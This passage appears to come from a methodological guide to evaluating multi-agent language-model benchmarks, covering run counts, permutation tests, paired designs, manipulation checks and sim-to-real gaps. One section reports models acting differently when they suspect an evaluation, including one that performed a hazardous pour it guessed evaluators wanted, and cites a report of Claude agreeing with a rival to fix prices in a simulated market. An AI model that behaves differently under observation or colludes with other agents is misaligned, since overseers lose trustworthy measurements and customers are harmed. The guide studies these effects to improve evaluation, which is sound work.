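Greenfield had eight runs with conversation and five without. There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of the 13 runs are labelled "without conversation". All eight runs with conversation had higher drift than any of the five without, so only the actual labelling gives a difference this large, and $p = 1/1287 \approx 0.0008$. In Riverton, five labellings, including the actual one, gave a difference at least as large as the one observed, so $p = 5/1287 \approx 0.0039$.

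Zheng and colleagues also switched off the software that summarised conversations for the agents. They compared three runs of agents that talked (average drifts of 2.000, 2.250 and 3.188) with three runs of idle agents without briefs (0.938, 0.688 and 0.688). The two sets do not overlap, but six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. The observed split and the same split with the groups swapped are equally extreme, and no other split is as extreme, so $p = 2/20 = 0.10$. An ordinary test that counted the 48 agents as separate observations gave $p = 0.00000006$.

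| Runs per condition | Possible arrangements | Lowest possible two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |

Three runs per condition therefore cannot produce a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Four can produce a p-value of 0.029, but only if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, so four is a bare minimum.

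A leaderboard needs more runs because it involves many comparisons, and some will look significant by luck. The Concordia Contest's 25 entries form 300 pairs, so a strict correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. Even with eight runs per entry, two agents would differ significantly only if the lowest score of one were higher than the highest score of the other.

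### Running candidates in matched scenarios

Some markets are richer than others, and that variation can bury a real difference between agents. A designer can remove much of it by running both agents with the same seeds and comparing their scores market by market. Here are invented earnings for two agents:

| Market | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
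| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.75 | 1.97 | 0.78 |

If the 12 runs had come from unrelated markets, the lead of 0.78 coins would have a standard error of 0.83 and mean very little. Treated as six pairs, the same numbers give a standard error of 0.26. If both agents' scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation across markets is $\rho$, then

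$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and so halves the number of runs needed.

The exact test for pairs flips the sign of each pair's difference instead of moving labels. If the agents are equally good, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign, so six pairs have $2^6 = 64$ equally likely patterns of signs. Agent A leads in all six markets, which gives a two-sided $p = 2/64 \approx 0.03$. With five pairs, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.06. Zhu and Chang (2026) used this test in *When Guardrails Look Effective* on four simulated hotel customers, averaging three repeats for each customer under each condition before pairing.

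Pairing cannot remove the randomness in what the models write, which accounted for 49.9 per cent of the variation in that hotel study.

The number of runs needed also depends on whether a claim is about particular scenarios or scenarios in general. A hundred runs in one market give a precise score for that market but almost no information about others. The Concordia Contest's mean score had a standard error of 0.005. If the averages for its 14 held-out scenarios had a standard deviation of 0.2, however, the standard error for new scenarios of the same kind would be $0.2/\sqrt{14}$, or about 0.05. For a fixed number of runs, using more scenarios makes the overall average more precise, though repeating each scenario a few times is still useful for measuring the noise.

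### Planning the number of runs

A designer can estimate the number of runs from a *pilot*, a small trial that shows how much scores vary. A common approximation for two unpaired agents is

$$n \approx \frac{16 \, \text{SD}^2}{\text{gap}^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs for each agent, SD is the standard deviation between runs, and the gap is the difference the designer wants to detect. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the 0.05 level. Halving the gap quadruples the runs.

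SocCogEval left open whether talking causes more drift than reasoning alone, but its results can be used to estimate how many runs a follow-up would need. In Greenfield, the gap between the two conditions was 0.23 and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.24, so a follow-up would need about 18 runs per condition instead of the original eight. In Riverton, the gap was 0.20 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so it would need about 53 instead of five.

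These figures assume that the true gap is as large as the observed one, but nobody knows yet whether it is. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) advises basing the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision. A gap chosen because it looks large in the pilot is probably an overestimate.

For matched scenarios, the number of pairs needed is about $8 \, \text{SD}_d^2/\text{gap}^2$, where $\text{SD}_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. In the invented example, detecting a gap of half a coin would take about 13 pairs, compared with about 131 runs of each agent in unrelated markets.

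Experiments with other kinds of agents suggest that researchers often use far fewer runs than they need. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095. When they compared two agents using the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. By the formula above, distinguishing two agents would take between 39 and 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

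Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on 500 programming tasks. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not help. At the typical level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Few social benchmarks have close to 500 scenarios to average over.

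Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, had 15 models each run a simulated export business ten times. Differences between runs of the same model made up 35.2 per cent of the variation in final wealth. They calculated the reliability of an average of $k$ runs from $R_1$, the reliability of a single run:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Reliability was 0.626 with one run, 0.893 with five and 0.944 with ten. The ten-run figure is high partly because the best model ended with nine times as much money as the worst, and models with adjacent ranks can still be impossible to separate. MiniMax M3 averaged $43,064 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $40,804, with standard deviations of about $35,000 and $46,000. Detecting a gap that small would take about 5,300 runs of each model, so a leaderboard should list them as tied. All the runs also took place in the same simulated world, and Pan and colleagues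 note that they did not test whether the ranking holds in others.

Other benchmarks are much less noisy. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use images and software tools, two models each ran the whole benchmark three times, with new simulated-user conversations each time. The standard deviations across runs were only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that stability varied with task difficulty and model ability. A designer therefore cannot safely reuse the number of runs from another benchmark, or even from a pilot with a different model.

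The pilot also needs more than a few runs. If scores roughly follow a bell curve and ten pilot runs have a standard deviation of 1 coin, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 coins. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it could be anywhere from half the pilot's estimate to more than three times that estimate. If the same standard deviation came from only three runs, the true value could be as high as 6 coins. A cautious designer plans for a standard deviation somewhat above the pilot's and fixes the number of runs before the main evaluation starts, because adding runs until one agent's lead becomes statistically significant would make false leads more common.

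## Checking that the score measures the named ability

Two kinds of test can help show whether a haggling score reflects negotiation or just readiness to agree, which more runs cannot reveal. A *manipulation check* tests whether an instruction or setting changed behaviour as intended, such as whether a seller told to be greedy charges more. A *positive control* is a case where the expected effect must appear if the measurement works. Zhu and Chang applied both to their own simulated hotel market, and most of their original result disappeared.

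### Two rules for a hotel market

In each run, a language model playing a hotel questions a guest for two rounds and then makes an offer. A copy of the same model plays the guest. Besides the room, the hotel can sell extras such as breakfast, a view or late checkout. Code assigns each guest a private value for every extra, and an *outside option*, which is the benefit of going elsewhere. If the guest accepts a set of items $S$ at price $p$, then

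$$\text{guest's gain} = V(S) - p - o, \qquad \text{hotel's profit} = p - C(S), \qquad \text{welfare} = V(S) - C(S) - o$$

Here $V(S)$ is what the items are worth to the guest, $C(S)$ is what they cost the hotel, and $o$ is the value of the outside option. All three results are zero if there is no sale.

Zhu and Chang tested whether two marketplace rules would raise welfare. An information rule blocks questions and answers about the guest's budget, urgency and outside option. A conduct rule allows only essential items in the basic package, so the guest can decline everything else. They simulated 30 guests with and without the rules, using three Qwen2.5 models. The rules appeared to raise average welfare by 87.4 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 35.0 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 28.8 with the 14-billion-parameter model.

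They then set four conditions that a simulation must meet before anyone can credit the rules with such gains:

1. The sellers respond to the incentive that the claim assumes, which here is profit.
2. Every condition follows the same protocol, apart from the rules under test.
3. The effect stands out from the variation between repeated runs.
4. The accounts are complete, covering the share of completed sales, each side's gain and total welfare.

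### One offer format for everyone

The original comparison did not meet the second condition. Hotels without the rules could offer only one package at one price, which the guest could accept or reject. Hotels with the rules listed a basic room and optional extras separately, and code picked the best combination for the guest.

The format alone can decide whether a sale happens. Suppose a guest with no outside option values a room at 100 and breakfast at 5, and the hotel wants 95 for the room and 15 for breakfast. The guest turns down a package at 110 because it is worth only 105 to them. If the hotel lists the two separately, the guest takes the room and skips breakfast. In the original program, a hotel without the rules could not have listed them separately.

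Zhu and Chang reran the comparison with one offer format and one choice procedure for all conditions:

| Model size | Original effect on welfare | Effect with equal protocol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The remaining gain at 14 billion parameters is odd, because each rule alone lowered welfare slightly, by 3.5 and 8.4, but the two together raised it by 23.8. About three quarters of that gain came from more guests completing a purchase (90 per cent, up from 77). The gain may be due to chance, since each guest had only one conversation in each condition.

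Other benchmarks have had similar faults in their code. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) checked a benchmark of four games and an auction against its raw transcripts. A limit of 1,024 tokens had caused some models to return empty answers, which the program silently replaced with fixed actions. This made the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, invalid. The benchmark had also compared the models' bluffing with the wrong theoretical rate.

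When a language model simulates the world, different things can go wrong in each run. *Memphis* (2026) describes a task whose result is a number of lamps. After each run, a separate model read every call to the model that simulated the world and judged whether anything outside the agent's control had changed that number. In the final round, it rated seven of ten runs fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair. A benchmark could publish such a rating with every score, though the auditing model can also make mistakes.

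### A seller told to seek profit

The hotel study's claim concerns self-interested sellers, so Zhu and Chang checked whether their sellers responded to instructions about profit. They gave the largest model three different prompts:

| Seller's instructions | Average profit | Probing questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the rules | 25.8 | 0.17 |
| Act in your own interest (standard) | 57.5 | 0.17 |
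| Push harder for profit | 33.8 | 0.83 |

The seller whose prompt put it under pressure asked about five times as many questions that could help it raise the price, but it earned much less than the standard seller. Each prompt was tested with only three guests and two conversations per guest, so the result does not show that pressure generally lowers profit. It does mean nobody has shown that these sellers seek profit, and a rule against exploiting guests can't be tested properly on sellers that may not be trying to exploit them.

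*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) reports a successful check, in which stricter confidentiality instructions led fewer agents to disclose private information. It simulated an office where personal agents divide up work for their users. Two of the users privately refuse to work with a colleague, and other agents keep asking for their reasons. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71 per cent of the agents revealed the preference, compared with 29 per cent under an ordinary instruction and 1 per cent under a strict one. Each level was tested with 140 agents.

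*What Makes a Sale?* (2026) checks whether sellers and buyers in a simulated shop follow their assigned strategies and personas, and whether the outcomes fit basic economic principles. Fruitville could use the same checks. A merchant described as stubborn should make smaller concessions than one described as easygoing, and Linnea should pay more for apples on average when she can resell them for more.

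### Repeating the best results

Zhu and Chang then ran three new conversations in each condition for each of the four guests who had gained most from the rules with the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Guest | Original effect | Average effect on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +251 | +83.7 |
| 2 | +191 | −68.3 |
| 3 | +270 | 0 |
| 4 | +204 | +135 |
| Mean | +229 | +37.6 |

Some shrinkage was to be expected, because extreme results are usually partly due to luck. The new average has a 95 per cent interval of −34.2 to 109.3, so the rules could have helped or harmed these guests. The rules accounted for only 4.9 per cent of the variation, compared with 49.9 per cent for differences between repeated conversations. Even at a temperature of 0.2, a single conversation was not reliable. With four guests, the study could reliably have detected only an effect of at least about 181, nearly five times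 the one it found.

### Scripted sellers as positive controls

If a simulation finds no clear benefit, there may be none, or the measurement may have failed to detect it. To find out which, Zhu and Chang replaced the language-model hotel with two scripts and ran both with 60 guests. One script always makes the most profitable offer. The other forces guests to buy extras that cost the hotel more than they are worth to the guests. For example, a late checkout that costs the hotel 20 and is worth 5 to the guest destroys 15 of value, whatever the guest pays for it.

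| Scripted seller | Change in guests' gain | Change in hotel's profit | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

The second script, the positive control, creates waste that the rules are designed to prevent, and measured welfare rises when they apply. The profit-maximising hotel already sells the most valuable combination and keeps the entire gain, so the rules can't improve total welfare, though they can move money to the guests. A report that gave only the guests' gain would make the rules look equally successful in both markets.

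Dave and colleagues used the opposite kind of control in their simulated AI market, where some benchmarks have secret test questions. In one condition, the secret questions rewarded the same abilities as the public ones, so secrecy alone should have had little effect. The consistent pattern from their main comparison disappeared in this condition, as it should if their explanation is right.

Zhu and Chang rate the original welfare claim *invalid* because the protocol differed between conditions. They rate the corrected comparison *inconclusive* because it passes the protocol and accounting checks but leaves incentives and stability unresolved. They do not conclude that the rules fail. The study used one family of small models, with the same model playing both sides. Hotels also had only two rounds of questions, which gave them little opportunity to exploit what they learned. Of the 60 guests,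 43 had an outside option with negative value, which made them unusually willing to accept an offer. A larger model might respond to the profit instruction as intended, and repeating the seller test on one would be inexpensive.

### The contest's ability tags

Smith and colleagues, who organised the Concordia Contest, looked for evidence of validity in its scores by estimating how each of the designers' ability tags affected them. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The organisers argue that a benchmark that successfully probes these abilities should produce this pattern.

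Any difficult setting would also produce this pattern. If agents did badly in pubs for an unrelated reason, such as confusing descriptions, every tag on Pub Coordination would appear to lower scores. The way the tags are distributed makes such explanations hard to rule out.

Persuasion, for example, is a tag on every substrate except Haggling, so comparing scenarios with and without the tag means comparing the other four substrates with Haggling. Anything that makes Haggling easier, including simpler choices or a generous scoring scale, will look like an effect of persuasion. Maeve's profit of 1 coin became a score of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.70 depending on the limits chosen for the market. If the other four substrates averaged 0.40, then with no change in any agent's ability to persuade, the persuasion tag would seem to raise scores by 0.15, lower them by 0.10 or lower them by 0.30.

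More runs would not solve this, because five substrates provide only five average scores, while eight tags and a baseline make nine unknowns. Many different sets of tag effects therefore fit the averages equally well. A statistical model can still give one estimate per tag, but the estimates then depend partly on the model's starting assumptions. Smith and colleagues may have used finer tags for individual scenarios than the ones they published. That would explain why they name coordination, but not hidden information or social networks, as a tag that lowered scores, although all three apply only to Pub Coordination.

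Smith and colleagues also estimated a profile of each agent's abilities using Measurement Layouts, a method that infers how strong an agent must be in each ability to have earned its scores. Persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the rational agent, and the lowest scorers were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But the method treats tags as sources of difficulty, so they first discarded every tag that was not associated with lower scores. The profiles therefore leave out the tags that contradicted the designers' expectations, and can't independently confirm the tag analysis.

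The profiles predicted unseen scores better than a simple average for many agents, but worse for others. The method's inputs also included the substrate each score came from and whether the agent was a resident or a visitor. Knowing that agents generally do badly in pub substrates may be enough to make a decent prediction, even if the ability tags are wrong. Smith and colleagues don't report how well the substrate alone would have predicted the scores.

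A more direct test would use two versions of one scenario that differ only in the ability they require. In the first version of the strike, the other workers have made up their minds, while in the second, two are undecided and respond to good arguments. The designer can then give an agent arguments known to sway those two workers. If the scenario measures persuasion, the arguments should raise the agent's score in the second version and leave it unchanged in the first.

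### Prompts that dictate the result

A benchmark's tags describe what its designers hoped to measure, but its prompts can lead the agents to do something else. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
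| Interaction | Agents respond to one another instead of to statistics from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain and update information over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts do not steer agents towards the result under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | 36.1% |

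Only 14 studies satisfied all six principles. The principles are for simulations that support claims about human society, so a benchmark of AI agents can ignore the last one, but minimal control matters for both. If the organisers describe every merchant as someone who "values fair deals", a high cooperation score partly reflects the agent's tendency to follow descriptions.

One of the audited studies simulated the spread of fake news. Its prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent.

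It is harder to say how common such prompts are. Six language models checked the instructions of all the studies and flagged excessive steering in 50.6 per cent of them on average, but the rate was 72 per cent for GPT-5.6 and only 27 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models agreed moderately with human judges (average kappa 0.49), partly because they often misclassified ordinary personality traits as steering.

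The Profile principle addresses the risk that copies of one model agree simply because they share the same habits. The 85.4 per cent compliance rate is weak evidence that studies avoid this problem, because a study passes if its agents have even one distinguishing attribute, such as a job. Two copies of a model may well behave identically as a baker and a blacksmith. In Pub Coordination, for example, four copies might all pick the first pub on the list, which would count as coordination. A designer can check for this by running the same copies without letting them talk. If they still end up in the same pub, conversation contributed little to their agreement.

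The audit also repeated five earlier experiments, applying its principles to each. Four of the reported effects weakened, disappeared or changed, but one, a pattern in how social networks grow, remained.

Changing a simulation's design can itself change the results. In a study of friends and enemies, the original prompts stated who liked whom, and 60.7 per cent of groups settled into the "balanced" pattern that a well-known theory predicts, in which, for instance, two friends share an enemy. When agents had to infer relationships from conversation, 34.4 per cent of groups did. The agents may have stopped following the theory or misread the conversations. A further test supports the first explanation, because adding interaction alone made almost no difference, while hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points.

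### Agents that recognise the test

The audit measured unawareness by whether six current models could infer each study's purpose from its instructions. They succeeded in 65.2 per cent of cases. Older models succeeded in 50.8 per cent in an earlier pilot. Newer models may be better at this, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Recognition depended heavily on the setting. The models identified 95 per cent of bargaining experiments such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. They identified 91 per cent of public goods games, but only 54 per cent of negotiations and 25 per cent of open-ended societies. Models would therefore probably recognise a market like Fruitville less often than a classic experiment.

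A model that can name an experiment when asked may not think about it during a run, or may not act differently if it does. Researchers look for evidence of such thoughts in the reasoning that models write as they act. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control simulated robots, models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of episodes where they acted step by step and saw the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39 per cent of the others.

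Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or an obvious hazard may have prompted both the suspicion and the care. Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model suspected an evaluation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to go ahead with a hazardous pour, and poured. Agents might also behave worse if they think nobody real is affected. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude, competing against other models in a simulated market, agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Claude also indicated that it knew the market was a simulation. The article offers no comparison with real customers, so any link between that knowledge and the price-fixing is speculative.

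Counting keywords is a poor way to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 runs for terms such as "evaluator" and "simulation", but manual review found that most matches were ordinary task language. The search also missed any suspicion that a model did not express or that its provider kept hidden. Suspicion can also be mistaken. Taraz and colleagues cite an incident in which agents acting on the real internet repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation.

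To test whether agents' beliefs about their situation affect the score, a designer can run the same market with a line stating that it is a test, with a line stating that real merchants will honour the deals, and with neither. If the first two versions produce different scores, the benchmark's usual score depends on those beliefs. If the scores match, the designer still has to check that the agents believed the lines. Removing obvious clues that the market is a test also helps. Dave and colleagues wrote their prompts in the everyday language of strategy teams and investment committees, and avoided the vocabulary of experiments.

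### Famous games under other names

The contest's Reality Show substrate uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, which textbooks discuss at length, so a model may repeat what it has read about them instead of working out what to do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested this in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* by disguising the Prisoner's Dilemma in stages. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds, and the table shows how often the first player cooperated.

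| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Fully disguised, with actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The payoffs are the same in every row. Removing the game's name made no difference to the three larger models, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" cut their cooperation by about half or more. They were evidently responding more to those words than to the name or the payoffs. Contrary to what its size might suggest, the smallest model defected in the famous game and often cooperated when the same payoffs appeared as an unnamed task. It would rank last on a cooperation leaderboard that used the named game and first on one that used the disguised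 version, though the first place is uncertain because the disguised results varied widely over only a few runs.

The models did not show more strategic skill when the actions had neutral labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 random games with the actions called Circle and Square. Six of these were social dilemmas, in which the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time. An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The best model played close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of the 48 games, and Llama 3 70B did so in none.

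All four models are old, and the table covers runs where they answered without reasoning first. When the larger models reasoned step by step, they mostly stopped cooperating, even in the named game. Current models usually reason before acting, so they may depend less on labels, but designers should test that on the models they use.

Models can also recognize a game despite its disguise. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways. In the best-known disguise of this kind, players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game as tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged on a three-by-three grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The models in the paper often named the hidden game in their reasoning, and they played about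 as well as they did without the disguise. A disguised scenario therefore needs its own manipulation check, such as asking the model afterwards whether the scenario resembled a familiar game.

Changing a game's payoffs guards against recall better than changing its names does. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues that tests built on named games cannot separate memory from calculation, and it generates a new table of payoffs for each problem. In games with two actions per player, showing models a few solved examples lowered their success rate from 34 to 10 per cent. The paper suggests that the models copied the examples' pattern instead of calculating.

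A benchmark can also change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. In the strike scenario, the boss might be bankrupt and unable to raise wages no matter how many workers walk out. The story still sounds like a call for solidarity, but the workers would now lose pay and gain nothing by striking. An agent that understands the situation should explain this to the others and go to work. An agent that strikes in both versions may be responding to the story rather than the payoffs, so its high score in the original version would be weak evidence that it can recognise an opportunity for mutual gain.

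## Checking whether results hold with people and deployed agents

An agent that ranks first in Fruitville may later negotiate with human shoppers or with other companies' AI agents. Its performance with each needs to be tested separately, in trials where people negotiate with it and in trials with agents like those in use, including their tools and their owners' instructions. Both kinds of trial test whether a score predicts performance in deployment, which Caban (2026) calls *predictive criterion validity* in *Measurement Without Validity*.

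A simulation can get every score wrong and still rank agents correctly. Let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s average score in the real setting and $s_i$ its average score in the simulation:

$$s_i = h_i + c + e_i$$

Here $c$ is an error that affects every agent equally, and $e_i$ is an error peculiar to agent $i$. The simulated lead of agent $i$ over agent $j$ is then

$$s_i - s_j = (h_i - h_j) + (e_i - e_j)$$

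The shared error cancels out when agents are compared. If simulated buyers pay every merchant half a coin too much, all the scores are too high but the order is right. But if they overpay only merchants who flatter them, the order may be wrong. A study of a single agent can measure only $c + e_i$, the sum of the shared and agent-specific errors, so it cannot show whether a ranking would hold outside the simulation.

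### Simulated customers and real ones

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured that sum for one agent, GPT-4o, on the retail tasks of τ-Bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test that Im studied. The agent must leave the shop's database correct and also give the customer all the information requested.

A language model normally plays the customer, so the first experiment varied that model. Over 115 tasks, GPT-4o as the agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 per cent with a copy of itself, 71.3 per cent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the customer model therefore changed the same agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

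Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, and picked three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then replaced the simulated customers, and each attempted four of these 18 tasks. This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50 per cent. The rate with US participants was 45.2 per cent.

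Those averages are close only because larger errors partly cancel. With people, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60 per cent of the time.

How the tasks were chosen probably explains part of the first error. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success fails five times in a row about one time in six ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$), so some of the "impossible" tasks may have had unlucky runs. Luck is a poor explanation for the second error, because tasks chosen at 60 per cent should drift up towards the agent's overall average of about 68 per cent, but the rate fell. However, each level had only three tasks, so one odd task could have a large effect.

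The simulation also matched some groups more closely than others. The last column below shows the average gap between the simulated and human success rates across the six levels of difficulty.

| Participants | Tasks completed | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
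| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, even after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. That difference was 8 points among the youngest participants and 19 among those aged 55 and over, although the older group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. One group was White and the other Black, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of race.

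Conversations with people also failed for different reasons from those with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40 per cent of those with simulated customers. But the human participants were pursuing invented goals, so their trial was itself partly a simulation. Someone told to exchange a keyboard they never bought may misread the instructions, while a real customer knows what is wrong with the keyboard.

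Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, all 165 τ-Bench tasks and 31 models acting as customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which created an "easy mode" for the agent. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human customers, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

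Neither experiment compared different agents, so neither shows whether the easy mode changes how agents rank. It plausibly could, because an agent that is good at drawing out missing details gets no credit for it when customers volunteer everything.

A conversation between one customer and one agent is also much simpler than a society. In a market, other merchants can overhear an offer, copy it or form an alliance against the merchant who made it. If a simulated player reacts unrealistically, the next player responds to that reaction, and the error may grow.

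### Human and simulated partners

Bargaining experiments suggest that errors can favour particular agents. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with several small OpenAI models in a price negotiation. People opened near the middle of the range that both sides could accept and settled at its midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini tended to settle at $225,000, the seller's lowest acceptable price, whether they were buying or selling. Some model-run sellers revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

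A buyer tested against such a seller could capture the whole gain without any bargaining skill, an advantage that a seller tested against a model-run buyer would not have. These models are weak by current standards, so the size of the effect may have changed, but a designer can easily check whether co-players reveal their limits.

People and language models can achieve similar total gains while behaving differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), both played the same multiplayer bargaining game. According to a summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), groups of people and groups of models gained comparable amounts overall. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. An agent that handles rejection badly could therefore do well among the models and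 poorly among people. The 2025 study recommends measuring how agents negotiate as well as how often they reach a deal and how much they gain.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of people and AI agents in a group. Each day, commuters choose between two identical roads. If $n$ of $N$ commuters take the same road, each of them needs $20 + 80n/N$ minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. In one condition, a daily message names the road that was less crowded the day before and warns that many drivers might switch to it.

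A warning about one road led about 96 per cent of the 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini to take the other. Their journeys averaged 95 minutes, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched to the emptier road would have cut its journey from 95.2 minutes to 26.4. Six groups of 20 people received the same message and stayed near an even split between the roads.

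Suppose a benchmark uses this game to compare two candidates, one that always takes the recommended road and one that always avoids it. The first would beat the second by nearly 70 minutes among the GPT agents, but both would need about an hour among people. The benchmark would therefore show a large difference in ability that would almost disappear among human drivers.

Ezaki and colleagues also put people and agents in the same groups. People increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, a difference the group's average would hide. The result depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also shifted away from the recommended road after the warning, but they did not settle on the other one, and neither did GPT-5.4 mini when it reasoned before choosing.

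### The dispute over simulating societies

Social scientists have argued for longer about whether language models can stand in for people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations of interacting language-model agents. In 22 of them, the main validation was entirely subjective, such as asking crowd workers or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable.

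Larooij and Törnberg criticise these simulations by comparing them with older ones, in which agents follow simple rules. Researchers can make an older model trustworthy by calibrating it carefully against data, or by keeping it so simple that anyone can see why it produces its result, as with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Larooij and Törnberg argue that both are harder with language models, whose behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody can readily interpret. Language models also cost so much to run that most of the studies relied on a single run.

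Larooij and Törnberg also argue that researchers often validate the wrong thing. The goal should be *operational validity*, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for the model's purpose. If researchers want to know how a change to a feed's algorithm affects social media users, the simulated users have to react to posts as real users do. Showing that simulated posts read like real ones does not establish this. Larooij and Törnberg concede that the field is young and that language models might let researchers study the role of stories in social life, which models built on simple rules leave out.

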